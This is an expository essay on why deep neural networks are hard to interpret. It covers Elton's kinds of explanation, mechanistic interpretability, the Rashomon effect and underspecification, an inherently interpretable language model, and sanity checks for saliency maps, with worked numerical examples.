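# Why deep neural networks resist interpretation, and what mechanistic and meta-level explanations achieve

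## Three kinds of explanation, and the case that deep networks are not interpretable

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by correcting the program's errors on many examples. A network is deep when its input passes through several successive stages of calculation. Deep networks now recognise images, translate between languages and run chatbots. Interpretability researchers try to establish why a given network produces its outputs.

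Deep networks are hard to interpret even though their makers can inspect every number in them. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a network completely, whereas a physicist always has to allow for a gap between a material object and the equations that model it. The difficulty comes from the millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, the functions nested inside functions, and training data too irregular for neat mathematical assumptions.

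### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and "activation" can also mean a whole layer's list of outputs.

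Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, a single layer of two neurons, and an output that is a weighted sum of their activations:

- first neuron: h₁ = ReLU(2a − 2b)
- second neuron: h₂ = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.5b)
- output: y = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂

For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, the first neuron computes 14 − 6 = 8. The second computes −3.5 + 1.5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 0 = 4. A reader can check this arithmetic and still have no idea what the network is doing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a record the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is rarely short or illuminating. It helps much more to learn that the network computes how far apart *a* and *b* are. The first neuron measures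 the gap when *a* is larger, the second when *b* is larger, and the output weights bring the two measurements to the same scale.

Training finds such weights by gradient descent. Suppose the weight on h₁ in the output were 0.4 instead of 0.5. The network would output 3.2 instead of the correct 4, and the squared error would be 0.64. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (3.2 − 4) × 8 = −12.8. A negative slope means that a larger weight reduces the error, so gradient descent raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.005 × 12.8 = 0.064. The output rises to about 3.71 and the squared error falls to about 0.08. Real training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together, on many batches of examples, to reduce a quantity called the objective, and nobody decides what a particular neuron is for.

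Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and are built much like the small network above. If x is the residual stream at one position, an MLP layer computes W₂ f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is a rule such as ReLU, and adds the result to x. The neurons of a language model are usually the units inside these MLP layers. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the scores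 into probabilities.

### What it can mean to explain a network

*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) distinguishes three things people may mean by explaining a network. The first and least demanding is an input-output description, an account in understandable terms that reproduces a large share of the network's answers. It may or may not match what happens inside the network. For the small network, one such description is "It gives the distance between the two numbers."

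A mechanistic explanation must, in Elton's words, "abstract faithfully (but approximately)" the transformations that data undergo inside the model. The idea comes from philosophy of science, where explaining a mechanism means identifying its parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour in question (Rabiza, 2024, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*).

A second small network shows why the difference matters. Its output is 2 × ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). For 7 and 3 this gives 8 − 7 + 3 = 4, and for any two positive numbers it matches the first network. For −2 and −5, the first network correctly outputs 3, but the second outputs 6. A description based only on their outputs for positive numbers fits both networks equally well, but someone who knew the second network's parts could have predicted this error.

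Elton gives the example of finding L1, the first lumbar vertebra, where doctors measure bone density. L1 looks much like its neighbours on a CT scan, so a radiologist works down the spine to T12, the last vertebra with ribs attached, and takes the next one. Elton suspected that his networks did something cruder, such as locating the bright object in the middle of the image or the one just above the kidneys. Either shortcut would often find the right bone but would be less robust than the radiologist's method.

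His evidence was indirect, because he inferred from the models' brittleness that they used a different method and had not traced the computation. Elton, Sandfort and colleagues (2020), in *Accurately identifying vertebral levels in large datasets*, had started from the opposite hypothesis, that a network could learn something like what radiologists do. With 44 training scans, their network found L1 in 70% of 40 test scans from a different medical centre and marked T12 instead in roughly 15%. A version trained on 215 scans reached 77%, and one trained on 249 reached 98%, or one error in 40 scans.

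None of these scores shows which method the network used. Testing it on patients with rudimentary or missing twelfth ribs, about 8% of people, could help. In a patient without them, the last-rib rule puts L1 one vertebra too high, while a rule based on the kidneys might still find the right one. Elton and colleagues report no such comparison, so the kidney explanation remains a plausible guess.

Elton's remaining kind, the meta-level explanation, accounts for a network's behaviour by its data, architecture (the layout of layers and connections), learning rule and objective, without describing its internal workings. Elton compares this to explaining what animals do by evolution and conditioning, without a detailed account of their brains. One meta-level explanation of the vertebra network's early errors is that it was trained on too few scans. The researchers could act on that explanation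 without knowing whether the network used ribs or kidneys.

### Elton's argument

Elton gave one section of his paper the title "Why deep neural networks are generally non-interpretable". His case rests on four premises.

1. Models that are equally accurate on the same data can differ inside, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Agreement with a network's answers is therefore no evidence that an explanation has found its mechanism.
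2. The existing explanation methods are unreliable. Each captures only some aspect of a network, several give different results after trivial changes to the input, and papers often show a few hand-picked cases.
3. The world is messy, and networks trained on it are messy too. Attempts to compress them into simple models of equal accuracy typically fail for images and human language.
4. Deep networks interpolate, which means that they fill in between nearby training examples, and they do not extract general rules. Elton drew this mainly from double descent, a pattern in how a network's errors change as it grows.

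Messiness and interpolation are more serious obstacles to interpretation than the differences among accurate models or the weakness of present methods. If the latter two were the only problems, better methods might still uncover the mechanism. But if a network has no short equivalent, a correct account of it will be too long to follow, and if the network has extracted no rules, the account will contain none. Elton sees a conflict between accuracy and relevance, because the more exactly someone describes how a network interpolates, the less relevant the description is to what its user wants to know.

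His verdicts on the three kinds of explanation follow from this. Input-output descriptions are often available, since a few rules may approximate a network's answers, but they don't explain how it works and can make people too confident about how it will perform on new data. Only mechanistic explanations help with worries about robustness, generalisation and trust, and these are hard to get for deep networks. It is a little unclear how hard he thinks this is, since he comes close to denying in the section title that deep networks are interpretable, but in the conclusion calls them only "very difficult to interpret". His argument doesn't rule out meta-level explanations, because people build the networks and know what went into them.

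Elton proposed that a deep network should output an explanation with each decision, and a warning whenever an input lies outside the range of its training data. He did not think people should give up deep networks for simpler models, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had urged for high-stakes decisions, since in many fields the best systems were all deep networks.

Later the same year, in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) connected the point about interpolation to the physicist David Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes from the sadness of the goddess Demeter would work as well with another god or another mood. Explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis leaves almost nothing to adjust, because the rest follows by geometry. Elton used Deutsch's idea to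 ask why scientific theories hold far beyond the observations behind them while deep networks tend to fail outside their training data. He noted that models with more adjustable numbers are easier to vary.

### The view that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, also inspired by Deutsch, take the opposite position. They argue that a network which handles new data well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. They reason that examples drawn from the world inherit its regularities, and that a network can succeed on unseen cases only to the extent that it has learned some of them. Those learned regularities must then exist as structure inside the network, and a good explanation exposes that structure.

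Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an old argument for believing in scientific theories, which holds that it would be a miracle if theories predicted so much without being close to true. Likewise, they argue, it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well while nothing inside them corresponded to anything in the world. Elton's view points to a weakness in this argument. If interpolation over a dense enough set of examples can produce the same success, networks could predict well without any such correspondence. The two camps therefore disagree about what trained networks have learned, a factual question that experiments can help answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and claim only that researchers have found real algorithms in some cases.

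Their position also gives them a stricter test for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A recipe that subtracts the smaller number from the larger is behaviourally faithful to the first small network above, but not explanatorily faithful, because no neuron in that network picks out the larger number.

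On this basis Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a procedure for choosing among likely next words, and perhaps a search tool or other networks. An explanation of how these parts behave together falls outside the definition.

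An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist in the model. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has a proper causal chain, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. It is less obvious what counts as real inside software. Rabiza assumes that neurons do, as mathematical abstractions of something that ultimately happens in hardware.

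A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate harder, which increases their average spacing, which lengthens the rod. Saying that the rod expanded because metals expand when heated cites a law but omits these steps. Correlations alone, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, and statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, are not causal-mechanistic explanations either.

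*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, defines an explanation as falsifiable if it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

Under this definition, neither an input-output description nor a meta-level explanation counts as mechanistic, because neither refers to parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make no value judgement about this. A network might contain an explanation in terms no human could grasp, but their project depends on this being rare. They call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument for it.

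Other researchers draw the boundaries more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the field as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining networks by their internal representations and computations, and adds that researchers in its different branches disagree about which internal objects explanations should use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, which is older than mechanistic interpretability but is now often treated as part of it. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property from a network's activations. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The same paper proposes to study how mechanisms form during training, which would connect mechanistic and meta-level explanations.

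### What a good explanation should allow

One can judge an explanation by what it lets people do. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) say it should help them predict what a network will do in new situations, control it by targeted intervention, and prevent unexpected failures. They argue that testing alone will not achieve this because the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover.

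Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem. A picture that highlighted the label as the important region would have been correct but would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases.

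An explanation of the vertebra network would have to meet the same demands. With a good one, a radiologist could predict which patients the network would get wrong, an engineer could change a few activations to move the mark from L1 to T12, and a hospital could detect when the network was relying on the kidneys. How precise the explanation must be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a fairly rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering a network, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires much more precision.

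## Brain-scan classifiers that agree on the diagnosis and differ inside

Elton's first premise was that models can be equally accurate but work differently inside. His real-world example was a group of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) trained the same network design several times. Its accuracy barely changed with the choice of training scans, but the brain regions it used to make diagnoses changed a good deal.

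### The Alzheimer's study

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain's grey matter. The researchers turned each MRI scan into a three-dimensional map of the probability that each small cube of the brain (a voxel) contains grey matter. Their main collection covered 336 patients and 330 healthy people. They kept 100 people from each group as a test set and divided the rest into five parts, or folds. They trained five networks, each on four of the folds, and held out a different fold each time to choose which version of the network to keep.

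All five networks did about equally well. Balanced accuracy, the average of a network's accuracy on patients and its accuracy on healthy people, ranged from 86% to 90% on the test set and from 85% to 92% on scans from a separate Australian study. The researchers also trained the network five times on the same scans, changing only the random starting weights. They report test scores for the five folds but not for these reruns, so only the folds provide evidence of similar accuracy.

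To find out which regions mattered, the researchers froze a network's weights and trained a mask that would make the network classify patients as healthy. At each voxel the masked scan has the value m × X + (1 − m) × 1, where X is the original probability of grey matter and m is a number between 0 and 1. If X is 0.4, then m = 1 leaves the voxel unchanged, m = 0.5 raises it to 0.7, and m = 0 raises it to 1, as if the lost tissue had grown back. Training favoured masks that changed few voxels, changed them in smooth patches, and switched the network's diagnosis to healthy. The result is a kind of heat map, which shows the parts of an input that mattered most to the output.

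The researchers compared masks in two ways. First, they added up the masking in each of 120 brain regions and measured how similar the two masks' totals were, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same distribution). Second, they applied a mask made in one setting to scans in another and recorded the probability the network still assigned to the right diagnosis. A low probability means the transferred mask worked as well as the network's own.

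| Masks compared | Similarity by region | Probability still given to the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One network, same patient at different visits | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| One network, different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Same training scans, different starting weights | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Different training scans and starting weights | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Changing the starting weights alone made almost as much difference as changing both the weights and the training scans. The last column is more important because it shows the effect of an intervention. After the researchers "restored" the tissue that one network depended on, another network still gave the right diagnosis with an average probability of about 0.8. The masking method itself was fairly stable, since masks made for the same network from the two separate collections of patients had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.99.

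Two networks can also look different only because the same computation is written differently in each. In the first small network of the previous section, replacing ReLU(2a − 2b) with ReLU(a − b) and doubling its output weight from 0.5 to 1 would leave every output unchanged, as would listing the neurons in another order. A comparison of weights would count the rewritten copies as different networks, but masking would not, since a rewritten copy responds to every masked scan exactly as the original does. So the masks revealed real differences in what the Alzheimer's networks compute.

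The networks also had a lot in common, which Elton's short summary of the study leaves out. For each of the five folds, the five most heavily masked regions included a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus, which Alzheimer's is known to damage. Other regions varied, with the amygdala appearing for three folds and the thalamus and the putamen for one each. The comparison with different patients is a little rough, because the researchers used much stronger penalties when they made masks for single scans.

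Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspected they had too few scans for the network to learn stable features. They warned that such pictures may be no use for studying how the disease varies from person to person, because retraining the network can change the picture more than switching patients does.

### Breiman's many good models

Breiman (2001) named the effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories of what happened. His main example was linear regression, which predicts a quantity by a weighted sum of variables. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, which use fourteen different variables between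 them. The only variable that appears twice has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Someone who saw only one of the three equations would get a clear but arbitrary idea of which variables matter.

Breiman had found the same thing in other kinds of model. He trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three input variables, starting from new random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also found that removing 2–3% of the training data for a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, could produce a quite different tree that was almost as accurate.

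Statisticians now call the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it as

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture, L(f) is the loss, which measures a model's errors, f\* is the best model in the class, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. For example, if the loss is the error rate, the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 11% of cases. Because the best model is often unknown, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from a reference model that performs satisfactorily. Listing the whole set is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*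 (2026) notes, so researchers usually sample it, for example by retraining.

A case with two inputs shows how such a set arises. Let x₁ be 1 if a patient's hippocampus has shrunk and 0 if not, and let x₂ record the same for the amygdala. Suppose that in the training data the two always agree, and that the patient is ill exactly when both are 1. Three models then make no errors at all:

- model A outputs x₁
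- model B outputs x₂
- model C outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2

Any other weighted average of the two inputs would perform equally well. For a patient with a shrunken hippocampus and a normal amygdala (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), model A outputs 1, model B outputs 0 and model C outputs 0.5. The training data included no such patients, so measuring accuracy on more data of the same kind could not have revealed the disagreement.

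### Equal on the test set, unequal under stress

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this pattern in networks of practical size. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained a network many times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), and then gave all the copies a harder test.

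They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted images.

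Even on ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they differed 51% of the time. Some of that was unavoidable, because the copies were right about only 26% of ObjectNet images and there are many ways to be wrong. Copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection disagreed less, but still differed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet images.

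The differences can matter to users. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how closely they followed gender stereotypes when matching pronouns to jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In another experiment, the performance of ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

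Other failures come from the training data. Some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training data, so training rewards their use, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such faults from those that appear in one copy and not in the next. The distinction also shows a limit of meta-level explanation. The training data can explain why all the skin-cancer networks use ink, but the data, architecture, learning rule and objective cannot by themselves explain why one BERT model relies on gender more than another, because the two models share all of these.

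*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines random elements of training, such as the order of the examples. It reports that among models of similar accuracy, at least one gives a conflicting answer in up to about 50% of cases. This share is called ambiguity, and it is a more sensitive measure than disagreement between two copies because a single conflicting model is enough for a case to count. Ambiguity stopped rising once the tolerance ε reached a moderate size. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models in a Rashomon set often disagree about which inputs were important, as well as about the answers.

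One model may therefore reject a loan application that an equally accurate one would have approved. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that the applicant may have grounds to question the fairness of the decision, and proposes bringing the models' predictions closer together where they conflict most, at some loss of accuracy. Disagreement can also be useful. If a hospital ran models A and B side by side, their conflict over the patient with the normal amygdala would show that the training data was not enough to determine the diagnosis. This is one way to build the warning Elton wanted for inputs outside the range of the training data.

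### An account of the model and an account of the disease

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example without a neural network. A standard epidemic model has two parameters, the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the average number of days D they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. Without intervention, however, about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second.

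Both models are completely transparent, so anyone can read off the two parameters and follow the calculation. That gives a correct account of the model, but even for models this simple, the account may be badly wrong about the disease. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds.

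A mask may correctly show that one of the Alzheimer's networks depends on the thalamus, but this is weak evidence that the thalamus matters in the disease, since most of the other networks worked without giving it much weight. The regions that all the networks relied on are better evidence, though still imperfect. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that their main collection left out patients with mixed forms of the disease and consisted largely of people with memory loss, which may have biased every network towards the hippocampus.

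The Rashomon effect does support Elton's view that worries about robustness and trust call for a mechanistic explanation. But it gives no reason to think that the mechanism of a particular network is beyond reach. Model A reads x₁ and ignores x₂, and the existence of model B does nothing to make that statement less true. A hospital that uses one network with fixed weights needs an account of that network and can ignore the ones it never installed. It would need to check the account again after retraining. (Whether one fixed network can have several correct explanations is a separate problem, which comes up later with a network that does addition.)

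With more data, the rival models' explanations may become more alike. Poiret and colleagues trained several kinds of model on five datasets, including credit and diabetes records, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. With fewer than 128 training cases, the explanations varied widely. As the number of cases grew, equally good models gradually became more alike in which inputs mattered to their predictions. This fits the suspicion that the Alzheimer's study had too few scans. But the models were of simpler kinds, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and the researchers left neural networks for later work. The kind of data also matters. Adding patients in whom x₁ and x₂ agree would not help choose between models A, B and C, however many were added, but a single patient in whom they differ could rule out two of the three.

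### The argument for looking for a simple model

Breiman thought accuracy and interpretability were usually in conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On one dataset of printed letters, a single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and a forest 3.4%. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

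Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Rashomon effect. They argue that if many models are almost equally good, there is a fair chance that some are simple enough to read, so researchers should look for them. Rudin also objects that the simple models Breiman meant were linear equations and trees that nobody had properly optimised, and that modern computers can find much better ones.

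Suppose that simple models are spread densely enough that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance d, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain a ball of radius d, the simple model nearest to the centre of that ball must also be in the set, and is therefore accurate.

The two-input example shows when this works. The models have the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, and a model counts as simple if it uses only one input. If the inputs always agree, every value of w is equally good, including the simple choices w = 1 and w = 0. If the inputs differ in many cases and the quantity to predict is 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, the simple models do worse. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 0.4, but the simple models output 1 and 0. With a small tolerance, the Rashomon set then contains only models with w close to 0.4,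 so it includes no simple model.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where many different models fit the data about equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes this situation, called the Rashomon effect, as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. No model does very well on such tasks, so a short list of rules has a good chance of matching the accuracy of more complex models. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, one team entered a readable model built from two layers of simple sums, and its accuracy was competitive with that of black boxes.

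Photographs are a less favourable case for simple models. A photograph usually contains enough information to determine what it shows, so accurate models can do much better than crude ones. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 show that the Rashomon set for image networks is large, but all of them were complicated networks, and changing the random seed is very unlikely to produce one that a person can read. Elton cites the finding that even heavily compressed models need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet. Rudin's group has built image networks that are readable in a weaker sense. One from 2018 identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts of known species. It reached about 80% accuracy on a standard collection of bird images, when the best system reached 89%.

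### A language model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger test, on language. Its model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests. It fills in blocks of 64 blank tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

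The researchers first compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used other language models to help label the training text with them. They then placed a "concept module" between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token. The module divides the transformer's last list of activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the network forms without labels, and ε is the remainder (unrelated to the tolerance above). Since a token's score is a weighted sum of these activations, it splits into the same three parts. For example, if the token "ballot" scored 5, the named concepts might contribute 3, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any one prediction.

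The equation alone guarantees very little. ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out, so the equation would hold even for a network that ignored its concepts completely. The researchers therefore trained the model to keep ε small. Concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions before instruction tuning and 89% after. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with a human label is smaller. Dropping ε would have brought the figure to 100%, but doing so in a trial reduced the model's capability so much that the researchers kept it.

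Researchers can also use the concepts to control the model. In a test on an early version, adding a concept's direction to the activations raised the concept's presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a score of 0.91 and noticeably better prose. Extra training on these interventions later improved both the concept's presence and the quality of the text.

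To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small gap that did not grow with scale. They compared the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with models from other organisations, which makes the module's effect harder to isolate. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues put it within about 10% of the comparison models on average and stress that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

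The gap was wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaMA3 8B 55.4%, and the average shortfall against the comparison models was about 26%. Less training and a shortage of mathematics and code in the data probably explain part of this. But even before instruction tuning, putting Steerling-8B and LLaMA3 8B in the same Rashomon set would require a tolerance of more than eight percentage points. This result falls short of the readable model with almost no loss of accuracy that Rudin argues is possible.

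Madsen and colleagues present the fixed library as an answer to the Rashomon effect, because every model trained this way would explain its outputs using the same concepts. That would make two training runs much easier to compare than two Alzheimer's networks, though they could still give a concept different weights in the same sentence. A concept may also contain information that its label doesn't suggest, as in the researchers' example of a "sports" concept that contains information about gender.

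They do not claim the whole model is understandable. The concept module could show that "state elections" raised the score of "ballot", but the transformer layers that determine whether a text is about state elections remain as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary language model.

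## Heat maps of images, tested on networks with scrambled weights

The masks that showed differences among the Alzheimer's networks were one kind of heat map, or saliency map. Much of the evidence for Elton's second premise, that existing explanation methods are unreliable, comes from tests of heat maps. By 2018 researchers had many methods for making these maps and often chose a method by how convincing its pictures looked.

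### From slopes to a picture

The simplest heat map takes the network's score for one class, such as "junco" (a small bird), and finds the slope of that score with respect to each pixel. The calculation is almost the same as in gradient descent, which uses the slope of the error with respect to each weight, but here the weights stay fixed. A pixel appears bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. For the small network that measures the distance between *a* and *b*, the slopes at *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 are 1 and −1, because raising *a* widens the gap and raising *b* narrows it.

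The gradient is a misleading measure of an input's contribution where a function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient attributes nothing to x, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

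Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, usually a black image. It averages the slopes along the straight line from one to the other:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's score, i labels one pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. For f with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the credit, or attribution, is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the change in the output because the attributions of all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

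The function g(x) = x/2 has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so x = 2 again gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. But raising x to 3 increases g to 1.5 and leaves f at 1. With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the total change from the baseline, whatever the function does near x. The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is 0 for f and 0.5 for g. Neither method is simply better, since integrated gradients accounts for the difference from a black image, while the plain gradient describes the effect of a small change to the current input.

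Even complete methods can divide the credit differently. SHAP, which Poiret and colleagues used, is based on switching the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging their effects. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

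They also required that two networks with identical outputs get identical maps. This keeps a map from depending on accidents of how training arranged the weights. The requirement also means that integrated gradients cannot provide a mechanistic explanation, because two networks that reached the same outputs by different steps would get the same map.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the modest requirement that a heat map explaining what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning.

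The researchers took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. After each step they remade the heat maps and compared them with the originals, using several measures of similarity. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

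| Method | How it makes the map | After scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activation grids, with weights from the average gradient | Changes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, but without the negative values that arise at each ReLU on the way back | Barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Barely changes |
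| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values | Looks similar, but the signs change |

(A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations.)

An integrated-gradients map can look much the same after the attributions behind it have changed. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a viewer could still make out the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled the weights in several blocks of the network. When they ignored the signs and ranked pixels by the size of their attributions, the new ranking also resembled the old one. But when they kept track of which pixels counted for the class and which against it, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

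In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The network memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its plain gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. The Guided Backprop maps also changed visibly, but still gave positive credit to most of the digit, and the integrated gradients maps still showed the digit's shape. Someone who saw only the maps from these last two methods could have taken them for sensible explanations, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

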